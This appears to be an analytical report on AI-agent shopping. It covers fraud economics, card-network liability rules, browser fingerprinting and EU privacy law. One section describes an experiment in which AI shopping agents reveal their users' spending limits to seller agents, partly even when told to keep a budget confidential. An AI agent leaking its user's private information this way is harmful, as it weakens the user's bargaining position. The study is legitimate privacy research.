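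Suppose 10% of agent orders are fraudulent and the shop can't tell which. It should accept them all, and it earns an average of $38 an order, which is $72 from honest sales minus $34 lost to fraud.

Suppose the platform then starts sharing a signal that flags 80% of fraudulent orders and 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 45 of the 900 honest ones. A flagged order has a 64% chance of being fraudulent, far above the threshold, so the shop declines it. An unflagged order has about a 2% chance, so the shop accepts it. Average profit rises to $61.60 an order. The signal saves the shop $27.20 in fraud losses and costs it $3.60 in profit from declined honest orders, a net gain of $23.60 an order.

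If only 1% of orders are fraudulent, the same signal is worth nothing. In 1,000 orders, it flags 8 of the 10 fraudulent ones, but also about 50 of the 990 honest ones. A flagged order therefore has only a 14% chance of being fraudulent, which is below the threshold, so the shop should still accept it. Since the signal changes no decision, profit stays at $75.80 an order. If the shop declined every flagged order anyway, its profit would fall by about $1.24 an order.

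| Fraudulent orders | Chance of fraud after a flag | Profit per order without the signal | Profit per order with it | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | $75.80 | $75.80 | $0 |
| 5% | 46% | $59.00 | $68.80 | $9.80 |
| 10% | 64% | $38.00 | $61.60 | $23.60 |
| 25% | 84% | $0, as the shop declines every order | $40.00 | $40.00 |

In this example, the signal starts to have value when about 1.4% of orders are fraudulent. That point is lower for a shop with thinner margins. If the machine cost the shop $380, its threshold for declining an order would fall to about 5%, and it should then decline a flagged order even at a 1% fraud rate. The signal would be worth about $2.20 an order at that rate. The platform's data could therefore matter to one merchant and not to another selling the same product.

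A signal that has no value alone may still matter in combination with others. At the 1% fraud rate, a flagged order has a 14% chance of being fraudulent. One more independent warning that is twice as common among fraudulent orders as among honest ones raises that chance to 24%, and the shop should then decline the order.

The table also shows that honest buyers don't always gain when platforms share more. At a 10% fraud rate, a shop without the signal serves everyone, while a shop with it turns away 5% of honest buyers. At 25%, a shop without the signal turns everyone away, while a shop with it serves 95% of honest buyers. The rule includes only the $80 of margin lost when the shop wrongly declines a buyer, not the harm to the buyer. It also leaves out the option of asking for another identity check, which may be cheaper than declining the order.

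### Fraud in early agent sales

The value of missing data depends heavily on how much fraud agent orders attract. In the most reassuring account, *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Sadanani of Stripe reports fraud rates "near zero" since the company launched its service for agent sales with retailers such as Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture. If those rates are below 1.4%, the signal in the worked example would add nothing for a shop with the same margins.

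But Sadanani doesn't give the exact figure behind "near zero", the number of orders, or how long Stripe waited for chargebacks to arrive. Stripe also sells the service. The early sales may not resemble later ones, since Stripe advises sellers to start with a small set of simple products that ship directly to the buyer's home. The clothing company URBN began with popular dresses and denim.

Stripe may also have replaced the missing signals with better ones. Sadanani agrees that browser fingerprints and mouse movements disappear when an agent makes the purchase, but says that Stripe usually knows the customer and the card from purchases at other businesses. That would explain the low fraud, but it wouldn't show that merchants can manage without data. The merchants Stripe describes still rely on shared information, which they get from their processor instead of the AI platform. A shop whose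 processor has a smaller network might do worse.

Riskified expects the opposite result. It warns that organised fraud groups could attack many merchants at once through AI checkouts and cause a surge in disputes. But it gives no fraud rate for agent orders and recommends that merchants buy guaranteed fraud decisions, which it sells. PayPal makes the milder claim that agents speed up familiar kinds of fraud without creating new ones, and it also has a protection programme to promote.

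These accounts are compatible if thieves haven't yet targeted agent checkouts much. Thieves can choose where to use a stolen card and have reason to prefer the route with the weakest checks, so today's low fraud rate may not last once more shops accept agents. Because chargebacks arrive weeks after the sale, a shop could pass the 1.4% point well before it noticed. Merchants may not know which orders to watch. In the Payments Association survey, 58% believed that agents had already made purchases on their sites, but only 27% were sure.

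Wrongly declined orders are harder to count than fraud, because a declined order never leads to a delivery or chargeback that would show whether the buyer was honest. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that declared automated clients could not read almost a fifth of merchant home pages. This suggests that shops lose some agent sales before any order exists, but it doesn't show how many orders they decline by mistake. A merchant could estimate this number by approving a small random sample of flagged orders and waiting to see which ones produced chargebacks. In the 10% example, each approved order would lose the merchant about $189 on average, so a small shop could afford to test only a few.

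## How card networks trade data for liability

Merchants pay for most online card fraud, but card networks let them pass some of the loss to the issuer in return for data. If a merchant tells the issuer enough about an order before charging the card, and the issuer accepts that the cardholder placed it, the issuer bears the loss if the order is fraudulent. This liability shift is the closest working precedent for the exchange that merchants now want with AI platforms.

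### 3-D Secure, step by step

Most of these exchanges use 3-D Secure, the issuer's check on the cardholder. When a person buys the $400 coffee machine on the shop's own website, the current version works as follows.

1. At checkout, a hidden frame in the shop's page can load a script from the issuer, which examines the browser directly.
2. The shop sends the issuer a request through the card network. It contains the card number, the amount, the IP address and browser details such as language, time zone and screen size. The shop can add the delivery address, the age of the customer's account and the number of recent orders.
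3. The issuer compares this with what it already knows, including whether the same laptop appeared in the cardholder's purchases at other shops, and computes a risk score.
4. If the risk looks low, the issuer approves and the customer notices nothing. Otherwise it challenges the customer, usually with a one-time code or a request to approve the purchase in the bank's app.
5. The issuer returns a cryptographic code as proof of the check, and the shop attaches it to the charge. The issuer can still decline the charge, for instance because the account is empty.
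6. If the cardholder later reports the order as fraud, the issuer normally can't recover the money from the shop, even if it approved the order silently.

The issuer pays in the last step because it had the data and made the judgement. The liability shift excludes some merchants and card types, and it covers only claims that the cardholder didn't place the order. A buyer whose agent bought a $600 machine despite a $400 limit could still file a dispute over the goods.

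The best public evidence on fraud comes from Europe, where merchants mostly use 3-D Secure to meet the legal requirement for strong customer authentication. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that authenticated card payments had lower fraud rates than unauthenticated ones. This result is more impressive because banks and merchants mostly skip authentication on payments they consider safe. Fraud rates were also about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Some of that gap probably has other causes, since thieves may prefer foreign shops anyway.

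The effect on approvals is harder to establish. Extra data should help an issuer approve unusual but honest orders, but if a merchant sends only its most suspicious orders through 3-D Secure, issuers may learn to distrust every order it sends that way. Figures on abandoned purchases come mostly from payment companies, which have a commercial interest in the results. Visa's figure, a 70% cut in abandonment with the current version of 3-D Secure, was a forecast.

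### Why merchants avoided the first version

The first version, launched in 2001, sent the issuer much less data, so issuers relied heavily on passwords. Customers often had to enrol in the middle of a purchase, then remember the password months later, and the form worked badly on phones. Murdoch and Anderson (2010) also criticised its security in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*. The password form usually appeared inside the shop's page without an address bar, so customers couldn't tell whether it came from their bank.

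The merchant got the liability shift but lost the sale whenever a customer gave up during the check. The coffee machine shop earns $80 on an honest sale and loses $340 on a fraudulent one. If 1% of orders are fraudulent and the check stops them all, it saves the shop an average of $3.40 an order. That saving is wiped out if more than about 4% of honest buyers give up. If the issuer challenges everyone and a quarter of honest buyers leave, the shop saves the same $3.40 an order but loses $19.80 in profit from abandoned sales.

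Now suppose the issuer has enough data to approve 90% of honest buyers without a challenge. If a quarter of the rest give up, abandonment costs the shop $1.98 an order, and the check pays for itself. So richer data helps the shop both by shifting the fraud loss to the issuer and by sparing most honest customers the challenge.

An order placed in a chat disrupts this arrangement at the first step, because the shop has no page where the issuer's script can run and no browser details to send, unless the platform supplies those details or opens a window for the check. If the issuer lacks this data, it has less reason to approve the payment without asking the customer to verify it.

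### Defeating a false dispute with past orders

3-D Secure works before the sale. Visa also lets merchants use data after the sale to challenge customers who deny orders they really placed. Some of these customers are confused. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4* cites a Visa survey in which 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate transaction for fraud.

Since April 2023, a rule called Compelling Evidence 3.0 has let merchants answer such claims by showing that the same customer bought from them before. According to Visa's *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023), the merchant needs two earlier purchases made 120 to 365 days before the dispute, neither of them reported as fraud. At least two of four data elements must match across all three purchases: customer login, delivery address, IP address, and device identifier or fingerprint. At least one of the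 matches must be the IP address or the device. If the evidence qualifies, liability returns to the issuer, which can take the case to arbitration if it has proof to the contrary.

The minimum age makes the earlier purchases better evidence. An issuer generally has 120 days to file a fraud dispute, so the cardholder would normally have objected to an older purchase by then if it were fraudulent. Requiring an IP address or device also makes sense, because a family member or a thief who has taken over the customer's shop account might use the same login and delivery address.

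Merchants can submit the evidence after a dispute or use it to prevent one. Visa's Order Insight service lets a bank's call-centre worker look up the order while the customer is on the phone. According to RapidCents, a payment processor, Visa says the service prevents an average of 40% to 45% of confirmed false disputes at participating merchants. Visa sells the service, however, and merchants that choose to participate may have unusually good records.

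Visa has also linked the rule to 3-D Secure. Visa says that in the US since October 2025, it has automatically checked whether purchases sent through its version of 3-D Secure qualify as compelling evidence, including those for which the merchant shares data without asking the issuer to authenticate the customer. Visa planned to charge for each successful qualification from April 2026, so a merchant can now get some protection by sharing data and paying a fee, without inconveniencing the customer.

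### When the matching IP address belongs to the platform

Suppose a customer has bought coffee from the shop on the same laptop for a year, then orders the machine through ChatGPT and falsely denies placing the order. The delivery address matches, and perhaps the login does too. But for the disputed order the shop has only OpenAI's IP address and no device information, so it fails the test despite its long history with the customer.

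The opposite error is possible once the customer has placed several orders in the chat. The platform's IP address may match across all of them, but it would also match for any other user. Cloud browsers create the same problem with device fingerprints, because two strangers using the same agent could easily share one. A thief who took over someone's assistant and ordered digital gift cards might therefore produce a matching login and IP address. The victim's purchase history would then seem to help the merchant defeat an honest claim, and the issuer would have to refute that evidence.

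| Disputed order | Earlier orders | Likely matches | Result under the 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own laptop | Own laptop | Address, login, device, perhaps IP address | Qualifies |
| Chat, platform's IP address | Own laptop | Address, perhaps login | Fails |
| Chat, platform's IP address | Chat, platform's IP address | Address, platform's IP address | May qualify on paper, but the IP match proves nothing about the buyer |
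| Chat, user's IP address passed on | Own laptop | Address, IP address if it hasn't changed | Qualifies |

Visa's 2023 merchant guidance lists "IP address" but doesn't cover the case where the address belongs to an intermediary. Later changes help only a little. For disputes from 24 October 2026, the earlier purchases can come from more than one merchant if the same acquirer (the institution that handles a merchant's card payments) processed them. According to RapidCents, a device identifier and a device fingerprint now count as one element, so a merchant can't use both to reach the required two.

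Customers aren't present when a subscription renews, so Visa lets merchants use the IP address from the first payment as evidence for later automatic charges, according to its *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023). Visa could similarly accept the IP address from which a user instructed an AI agent to make a purchase. The platform would have to record that address and pass it to the merchant, who would have to keep it for up to a year to use it in a dispute.

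### Wallets that hide the card number

Banks and merchants already accept an intermediary that withholds data. When someone adds a card to a mobile wallet such as Apple Pay, the card network issues a network token, a substitute card number tied to that phone. The bank that issued the card decides whether to allow this and can verify the cardholder first. For each payment, the person unlocks the wallet with a face, fingerprint or passcode, and the phone sends the token with a one-time code. The merchant never learns the real card number. The network converts the token back to the card number for the bank, which also knows that the payment came from the enrolled phone.

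When merchants stop receiving card numbers, many lose a way of recognising returning customers. The card standards body EMVCo responded with a separate reference number that links payments from the same account but can't be used to pay. In return for giving up card numbers, merchants have fewer to lose in a data breach, and the issuer often takes the fraud loss for online wallet payments, as it does after 3-D Secure.

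The security of a card stored on a device depends on the check made at enrolment. In early 2015, soon after Apple Pay's launch, thieves loaded stolen cards into it because some US banks verified new enrolments poorly. At payment, the phone correctly verified the thief as its user, even though the card belonged to someone else. An AI platform that enrols cards for its agents faces the same risk.

Mastercard is building on this model with Agent Pay, which American Banker notes ties agents to cardholders through the same token system that secures mobile payments. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, an agent that logs in to a customer's shop account must submit an agent token instead of paying with the card saved there. Otherwise, the issuer can't tell that an agent made the purchase or apply the right controls.

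But wallets hide much less from merchants than AI platforms do. A person who pays with a phone has usually visited the shop's own site or app, so the merchant still sees the connection and the device. The wallet also has evidence that its owner was present when the payment was made. An assistant can match this evidence if it asks for a fingerprint before each purchase, but not if it buys concert tickets while the user is asleep.

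The same Mastercard guide describes a way to restore some of what the merchant loses, in which approved agents send a signed token that identifies the consumer. Visa's version can also carry device and location identifiers. If merchants could use those identifiers under Compelling Evidence 3.0, a chat order might qualify again. Mastercard, though, recommends the consumer token for loyalty discounts, product recommendations and "personalized pricing", and discusses fraud mostly as a risk to the token itself. A merchant could use the same token to recognise a buyer in a refund dispute and when setting a price.

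### The networks' 2026 rules for agents

Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, summarises the main duties. An agent platform must get the cardholder's consent before obtaining a token and verify their identity before storing card details. The agent may only buy according to criteria the cardholder set, and the payment instructions must have an expiry date. The platform must keep order confirmations for at least 120 days, the usual period for fraud disputes.

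Visa had no separate dispute category for agents, so a cardholder who disputed an agent's purchase as unauthorised used the same category as for any other online fraud. The older payment categories also fit agents poorly. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, considers an agent that pays days after the instruction, at a merchant it chose itself. If the merchant treats the payment as customer-initiated, the rules expect a person to be present for authentication. If the merchant treats it as merchant-initiated, like a subscription charge, the payment must be linked to an earlier one by the customer, which may not exist.

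EMVCo's September draft addresses standing instructions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase takes the total over the limit, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A signed record of the limit wouldn't show how much the agent had already spent. If the purchases are at different shops, no shop sees the total, and the issuer sees the charges but may not know the limit.

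EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", shared records where authorised parties could register a user's instruction, look it up and update its status before, during and after a payment. An issuer could then decline a grocery order that exceeds the number the user authorised. But the records would also show what people intend to buy and how much they are willing to pay, which sellers would like to know for other reasons. The rules on who may look up which details therefore matter as much as the data format.

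No company has to adopt the proposal yet. EMVCo has deferred changes to 3-D Secure and ways to identify agents and mark their payments, and may cover them in later publications. Eric Grover, a payments consultant quoted in Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), calls reaching agreement among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

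In a separate effort, Visa and Mastercard are working on agent identity with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company that runs the Alipay+ wallet network. Ant International (2026) calls the joint scheme "Know-Your-Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks must carry out. The three companies plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, certify that the agent meets shared security and behaviour requirements, and monitor its transactions continuously. Each network would still make its own decisions. The work began in September through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank, and the companies are still looking for common principles.

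The word "or" in the list of validated parties is important. If an agent were linked only to its operator, a merchant would know which company to complain to, but not whether the user owns the card.

American Express has gone furthest in taking on losses. In April 2026 it announced that it would protect cardholders when a registered agent makes a mistake. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that an executive said the company would cover the cost if, for example, a customer asked for green shoes and got a non-refundable red pair. Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must send the company the purchase instruction that the cardholder authenticated. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. At the time, American Express described the protection as a future benefit and said full terms would follow.

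This is a direct trade of data (the user's instruction) for liability. A user whose agent bought a $600 coffee machine against a $400 limit would have an easy claim. A one-hour flight connection that the user never ruled out would probably not qualify. Under the terms, American Express may also reject claims that depend on subjective words such as "best", so the cover is weakest for loosely worded requests, which an agent can most easily misjudge.

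American Express can make this promise more easily than Visa because it is a network, issuer and acquirer at once. It can collect the instruction, approve the charge, handle the dispute and absorb the loss without negotiating with thousands of banks.

### Where the card analogy breaks down

Card networks can make these trades because their contracts cover everyone involved. A network can specify which data to send, decide who pays when it is missing, and penalise those who break the rules. In April 2026, Visa launched a US programme for merchants that share more authentication data, warning that poor-quality data wouldn't qualify and might lead to compliance enforcement.

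The networks can extend this control to AI platforms that want agent tokens, since they can refuse to issue them. But platforms have less incentive to share data than merchants do under 3-D Secure. There, a merchant gains by sharing its data because it would otherwise bear the loss. In a chat purchase, the platform holds the data but the merchant still bears the loss. Moving that loss to the issuer would benefit the platform only in that more of its orders might succeed, so the network would have to require the data or pay for it. The network has no such control over an agent that types an ordinary card number into a web form or pays outside the card system.

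Almost none of the card-network analogy applies outside payments. The owner of a copied website and the stranger who receives abusive messages have no issuer to take over the loss, and even if they did, it's hard to say how much liability would shift. Compelling Evidence 3.0 also relies on earlier transactions between the merchant and the cardholder, and a stranger has no such history.

Sharing data through an AI platform also raises different privacy risks from 3-D Secure, where most of the data goes to a bank that already knows the cardholder's name, address and spending. Sending the same data to a stranger could identify the user to someone who may be angry with them, and no network can penalise the stranger for misusing it. No organisation sets terms between AI platforms and these strangers as a card network does between banks and merchants, so a platform can ignore a website owner's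 complaint without losing access to anything it needs.

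## What the signals reveal about the user

A merchant that completes a sale already has the buyer's name, email and delivery address. Device fields such as time zone and window size can let the merchant link that order to other visits in which the buyer gave no name. Even if the platform withholds every device field, the agent's conversation with a seller may show how much its user is willing to pay.

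### How harmless fields add up

Researchers measure identifying information in bits. If a share p of people have a trait, learning that someone has it gives −log2(p) bits. A trait that half of all people share gives 1 bit, and one that an eighth share gives 3. Each further bit halves the number of people who fit, so picking one person out of 340 million Americans takes a little over 28 bits.

A field's entropy is the information it reveals, averaged over all users. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) calculates entropy from the browsers of 8,400 US survey participants, but uses screen size instead of the viewport (the window size). *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues, 2020) gives the viewport's entropy, based on 4.1 million fingerprints collected on a French website.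 Together, the two studies cover four kinds of data that Google sends to merchants.

| Field | Average information | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Viewport height | 8.5 bits | French website |
| User agent (browser and operating system) | 4.6 bits | US participants |
| Time zone | 2.1 bits | US participants |
| Language | 1.7 bits | US participants |
| Simple sum | 16.9 bits | Mixed |

If the fields were unrelated, 16.9 bits would narrow the search to one person in about 120,000, or some 2,800 Americans. The true figure is lower, because bits add up only when fields are independent. About one American in six lives on Los Angeles time (2.6 bits) and about one in nine lives in California (3.2 bits). Knowing both gives 3.2 bits, not 5.8, since nearly every Californian is on Los Angeles time anyway. In general, the joint entropy of fields A and B is

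H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A; B),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one field already reveals about the other.

In the US data, the separate entropies of user agent, language, time zone and screen size add up to 13.9 bits, yet all 13 fields that Berke and colleagues combined gave only 12.1 bits. Overlap between fields explains part of the gap. Sample size may explain some of the rest, because 8,400 people can't yield more than about 13 bits however different their browsers are. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) estimated the overlap between pairs of fields on real Chrome browsers and found that language and screen size were correlated.

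Combining the IP address with the user agent makes a user much easier to identify. *Web Tracking* (Bujlow, Carela-Español and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate of 11.6 bits of identifying information for the user agent alone and 20.3 bits for the two together. A home connection usually serves one household, but a campus or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address.

Averages also hide unusual users. The buyer in Google's sample message has a viewport 2,036 pixels wide and 1,991 high, which is nearly square and taller than most screens. That buyer would be much easier to recognise than someone with a maximised window on a common laptop.

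### How many browsers are unique

Since 2010, researchers have collected browser fingerprints and counted how many appear only once. Bacis and colleagues review the early studies.

| Study | Sample | Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Panopticlick, 2010 | 470,161 fingerprints from volunteers | 83.6% |
| AmIUnique, 2016 | 118,934 fingerprints from volunteers | 89.4% |
| French website, 2018, 17 fields | About 2 million fingerprints | 33.6% |
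| Same French website, over 200 fields | About 4 million fingerprints | 81% |
| US survey participants, 2023, 13 fields | 8,400 browsers | 60% |

The volunteers had mostly heard of the projects through technology sites and may have had unusual computers, while the French site drew ordinary readers. Collecting more fields on that site raised the share of unique browsers again. Phones were harder to tell apart because only about 42% of their browsers were unique, compared with 84% on desktops.

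In *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, a 2026 study of browser graphics, 1,091 of 1,095 participants had a unique fingerprint. Small samples inflate such figures because each browser has fewer others to match. In the same data, the browser and operating system alone gave only about 3 bits of entropy, so Google's short list reveals far less than a full fingerprint. In *An Improved Entropy Measure for Web Browser Fingerprinting Risk*, Berke, Bacis and Syed (2026) show that ordinary entropy also grows with sample size. They recommend Tsallis entropy instead, which is the probability that two randomly chosen users have different values.

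Browser makers have been reducing what sites can learn about users. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that giving sites standard values for screen size and processor cores cut the share of Firefox users who look unique from about 35% to 20%. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* says Firefox still reveals the real time zone because calendar and conferencing sites need it. These protections don't help a buyer who uses an AI platform's own phone app, since the app can read the phone's settings directly and the platform decides what to forward.

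### What the agent's conversation gives away

Sellers want to know the most each buyer would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether an AI shopping agent reveals that amount without stating it.

In the experiment, one agent shopped for wireless headphones for an imaginary consumer. A second agent played a sales assistant with five products priced from $49.99 to $399.99. It was instructed not to bring up budgets, and could give up to 10% off if the buyer asked. After up to four rounds of conversation, a third agent estimated the buyer's maximum price from the transcript, without seeing the product catalogue. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, played every role.

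The researchers ran 720 conversations. In half of them, the buyer's agent received a short description of the consumer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile who had spent thousands on a home listening setup. The researchers had assigned each of the six descriptions a maximum price between $50 and $500, which these agents never saw. In the other half, the buyer's agent received the maximum price itself, with strict instructions to keep it confidential.

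The main measure is the slope, or how many dollars the estimate rises for each extra dollar in the assigned price. A slope of 1 means the estimates rise dollar for dollar with the assigned price, and 0 means they don't respond to it.

| What the researchers changed | Slope | Average estimate for the $50 buyer | Average estimate for the $500 buyer | Average error, all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
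| Description, no dollar figure | 1.00 | $88 | $510 | $48 |
| Description without any words about money | 0.85 | $142 | $520 | $58 |
| First version, with personal details deleted from the transcript | 0.93 | $91 | $486 | $50 |
| Confidential dollar budget | 0.21 | $111 | $222 | $92 |

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning that an agent representing a particular person shops the way that person would. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference between two models, while the audiophile's agent asked technical questions and didn't object to the $399.99 pair. Deleting the student's occupation from the transcript did not remove the hesitation.

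The deletion test did not remove every clue to a buyer's budget. The model removed jobs, hobbies, possessions and financial circumstances, but it kept reactions to prices by design, and one cleaned transcript still asked for something "reasonably priced". A separate test removed dollar amounts and common budget phrases. The third agent still ranked the six buyers correctly, but it guessed $1,390 for the audiophile whose budget was $500. A real seller knows its own prices, so it could correct for much of that error.

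Another 450 conversations with reworded descriptions and instructions gave the same overall slope, but the wording changed the estimates for individual buyers. Three descriptions meant to suggest a $300 buyer produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the buyers were imaginary. Real graduate students sometimes spend $500 on headphones, and the experiment can't show how well an agent's behaviour would predict what they would pay. The same model played the buyer and the estimator, so the two may have shared stereotypes about students and audiophiles. Alavi and Nozari argue from theory that other models would behave similarly, but they tested only one.

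The confidential budget leaked much less, which suggests that users could protect themselves by giving a budget instead of personal details. But the agent would then know less about what suits them, and an assistant that remembers months of conversation may already have those details. *Paying to Know*, a 2026 paper on markets for product information, argues that good shopping agents need a model of the person's tastes and thresholds, and treats the leak of what they would pay as an ethical question.

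Alavi and Nozari propose turning the description into a generic query before it reaches the seller, varying the persona between sessions, or pooling buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. They didn't test these defences, and each would make the agent less personal or less consistent.

The risk depends on how the agent shops. In the chat purchase of the $400 coffee machine, the merchant learns which item to send and where, and has no negotiation to analyse. If the agent first questions the shop's own sales agent, withholding the buyer's IP address and time zone would make the buyer harder to recognise, but the shop could still estimate the buyer's spending limit from the agent's questions.

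### Personal prices, linked purchases and refused buyers

Suppose the shop, which pays $320 for each coffee machine, has two interested buyers. One would pay up to $500 and the other up to $360. At the list price of $400, the shop sells one machine and earns $80. If it knew both limits, it could charge $500 and $360 and earn $220. The first buyer would pay $100 more, and the second would get a machine they would not have bought at $400.

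Research that Alavi and Nozari cite fits this pattern. Dubé and Misra found in 2023 that personalised pricing raised sellers' profits substantially, with mixed effects on consumers. Shiller showed in 2020 that browsing histories alone predicted well what people would pay. The headphone experiment suggests a possible new source of this information, but its seller never used an estimate to set a price.

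Device fields reveal much less about the user. Berke and colleagues trained a simple model to predict participants' demographics from 13 browser fields. Given one person from a household earning under $50,000 and one from a richer household, it would identify the poorer one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did somewhat better on race, at about 70% for Asian participants. A single field can reveal more. Hispanic participants made up 11% of the sample but over 45% of those whose language setting included US Spanish. A shop could therefore treat a group differently without identifying anyone in it.

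A seller can link purchases most easily by email address, which Google sends with each order. Device fields matter more when a buyer uses several addresses or only browses. Fingerprints change often, for instance after a browser update, but commercial services allow for this. In *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026) tested Fingerprint Pro as customers. The service combines browser data with cookies and IP addresses to give each visitor an identifier. The researchers sent it 2,000 different artificial fingerprints, and about a third of the Mac fingerprints and a quarter of the Windows ones shared an identifier with another. This tolerance lets the service recognise a returning visitor whose browser has changed, but could also make it confuse two people with similar computers.

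The same service gives its customers signals they could use to refuse unusual buyers. It scores how improbable a browser looks and reports private browsing, VPNs (which hide a user's IP address) and privacy settings. A shop that declines orders based on these signals would turn away some thieves, but also people who value privacy. Blocking a shared IP address because of one person's fraud could also shut out everyone else on that network. Older and poorer participants in the US data were more likely to have unique fingerprints, so a rule against rare devices would probably affect them more. Luo and colleagues show what a shop can detect, but the number of honest buyers it refuses would depend on its own rules.

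### The merchants' reply

Merchants can reply that most of them already collect these data. A buyer who opened the shop's website would have revealed all of these fields, and others such as fonts and graphics hardware, regardless of how privacy law classifies them.

Measurements largely support this. Bacis and colleagues found that shopping sites read considerably more identifying information from browsers than law and government sites do. Studies that use automated visits probably understate the practice. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) followed 30 people's browsing for ten weeks and found that automated visits missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites those people encountered, partly because the software couldn't log in. For a completed order, then, Google's list reveals less about the buyer than an ordinary visit does.

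A shop already receives a buyer's IP address when they visit its website, but an agent may also contact shops the buyer would never have visited. Someone comparing coffee machines might open three shops' websites, while an agent could query fifty. If the platform sent signals with every catalogue request, the other 47 shops would also receive the buyer's IP address. Google mostly avoids this by waiting until the purchase to send signals.

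Buyers also lose some control over what the shop learns about them. On the shop's website, they can use a browser that disguises their screen size or a VPN that hides their IP address. When a platform forwards these details, it chooses which ones to send. Buyers who negotiate directly can also keep their spending limit private, whereas an agent's questions might reveal it to a shop that also has the buyer's name and device details.

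The reply fails for affected parties outside commerce, because a stranger who receives an abusive message usually doesn't get the sender's IP address, time zone or window size with it.

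## What privacy law allows a platform to share

A shop that reads the time zone of a visitor's laptop collects the data itself. When Google forwards the same time zone with an order, it discloses data about its own user to another company, and it needs legal grounds to do so even if the shop would have collected the data anyway. In the EU and the UK, a company must justify every use of personal data. The US has no such general federal rule. It has separate statutes for messages, financial records and credit reports, and state privacy laws that mostly give people a right to opt out.

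What a platform may share depends mostly on older privacy law, because laws written for AI change little here. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act also does not deal adequately with agents that carry personal data from one part of a person's life into another.

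### Whether the recipient holds personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The UK kept a close copy of the regulation after leaving the EU. The GDPR might not apply to what a recipient does with a signal if the recipient can't identify anyone from it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

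The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte with each name replaced by a code, a technique called pseudonymisation. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that Deloitte had no access to the registration data and couldn't tell whether a comment came from one person or several. Some of the people affected complained that the Board had never told them about Deloitte.

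Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The case concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board had collected and passed to Deloitte with codes in place of names. The codes could make people unidentifiable to Deloitte, as long as Deloitte couldn't undo them, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) points out. But the Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the Court judged that duty from the Board's side when it collected the comments, and the Board knew who everyone was.

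Unlike Deloitte, the shop selling the $400 coffee machine knows who the buyer is, so any IP address, time zone or risk score that arrives with the order is personal data for the shop. The same is true for the issuer, which knows its cardholder.

The ruling could matter more when the recipient doesn't know the user. Suppose the owner of a copied website complains to the AI platform, which replies with a code that lets the owner recognise the responsible user next time. The code may not be personal data for the owner, who can't connect it to a name. But the GDPR's test of whether someone is identifiable also covers "singling out", and a code that lets a website refuse one particular user arguably singles that user out. Either way, the platform would have to tell its users that it gives out such codes.

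An IP address may be easier to trace than a code. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court held that a visitor's IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to get the internet provider's records, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack.

EU regulators have started to build the 2025 ruling into their guidance. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepts in draft guidelines that one dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the Board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

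Lawmakers may also change the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have added to the GDPR a rule that information isn't personal data for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that companies in one processing chain could then reach different conclusions about whether the same data is personal. This could happen in an agent purchase, where the platform, the payment processor, a fraud vendor and the merchant may each hold the same signal. However, the 2025 ruling already allows such differences.

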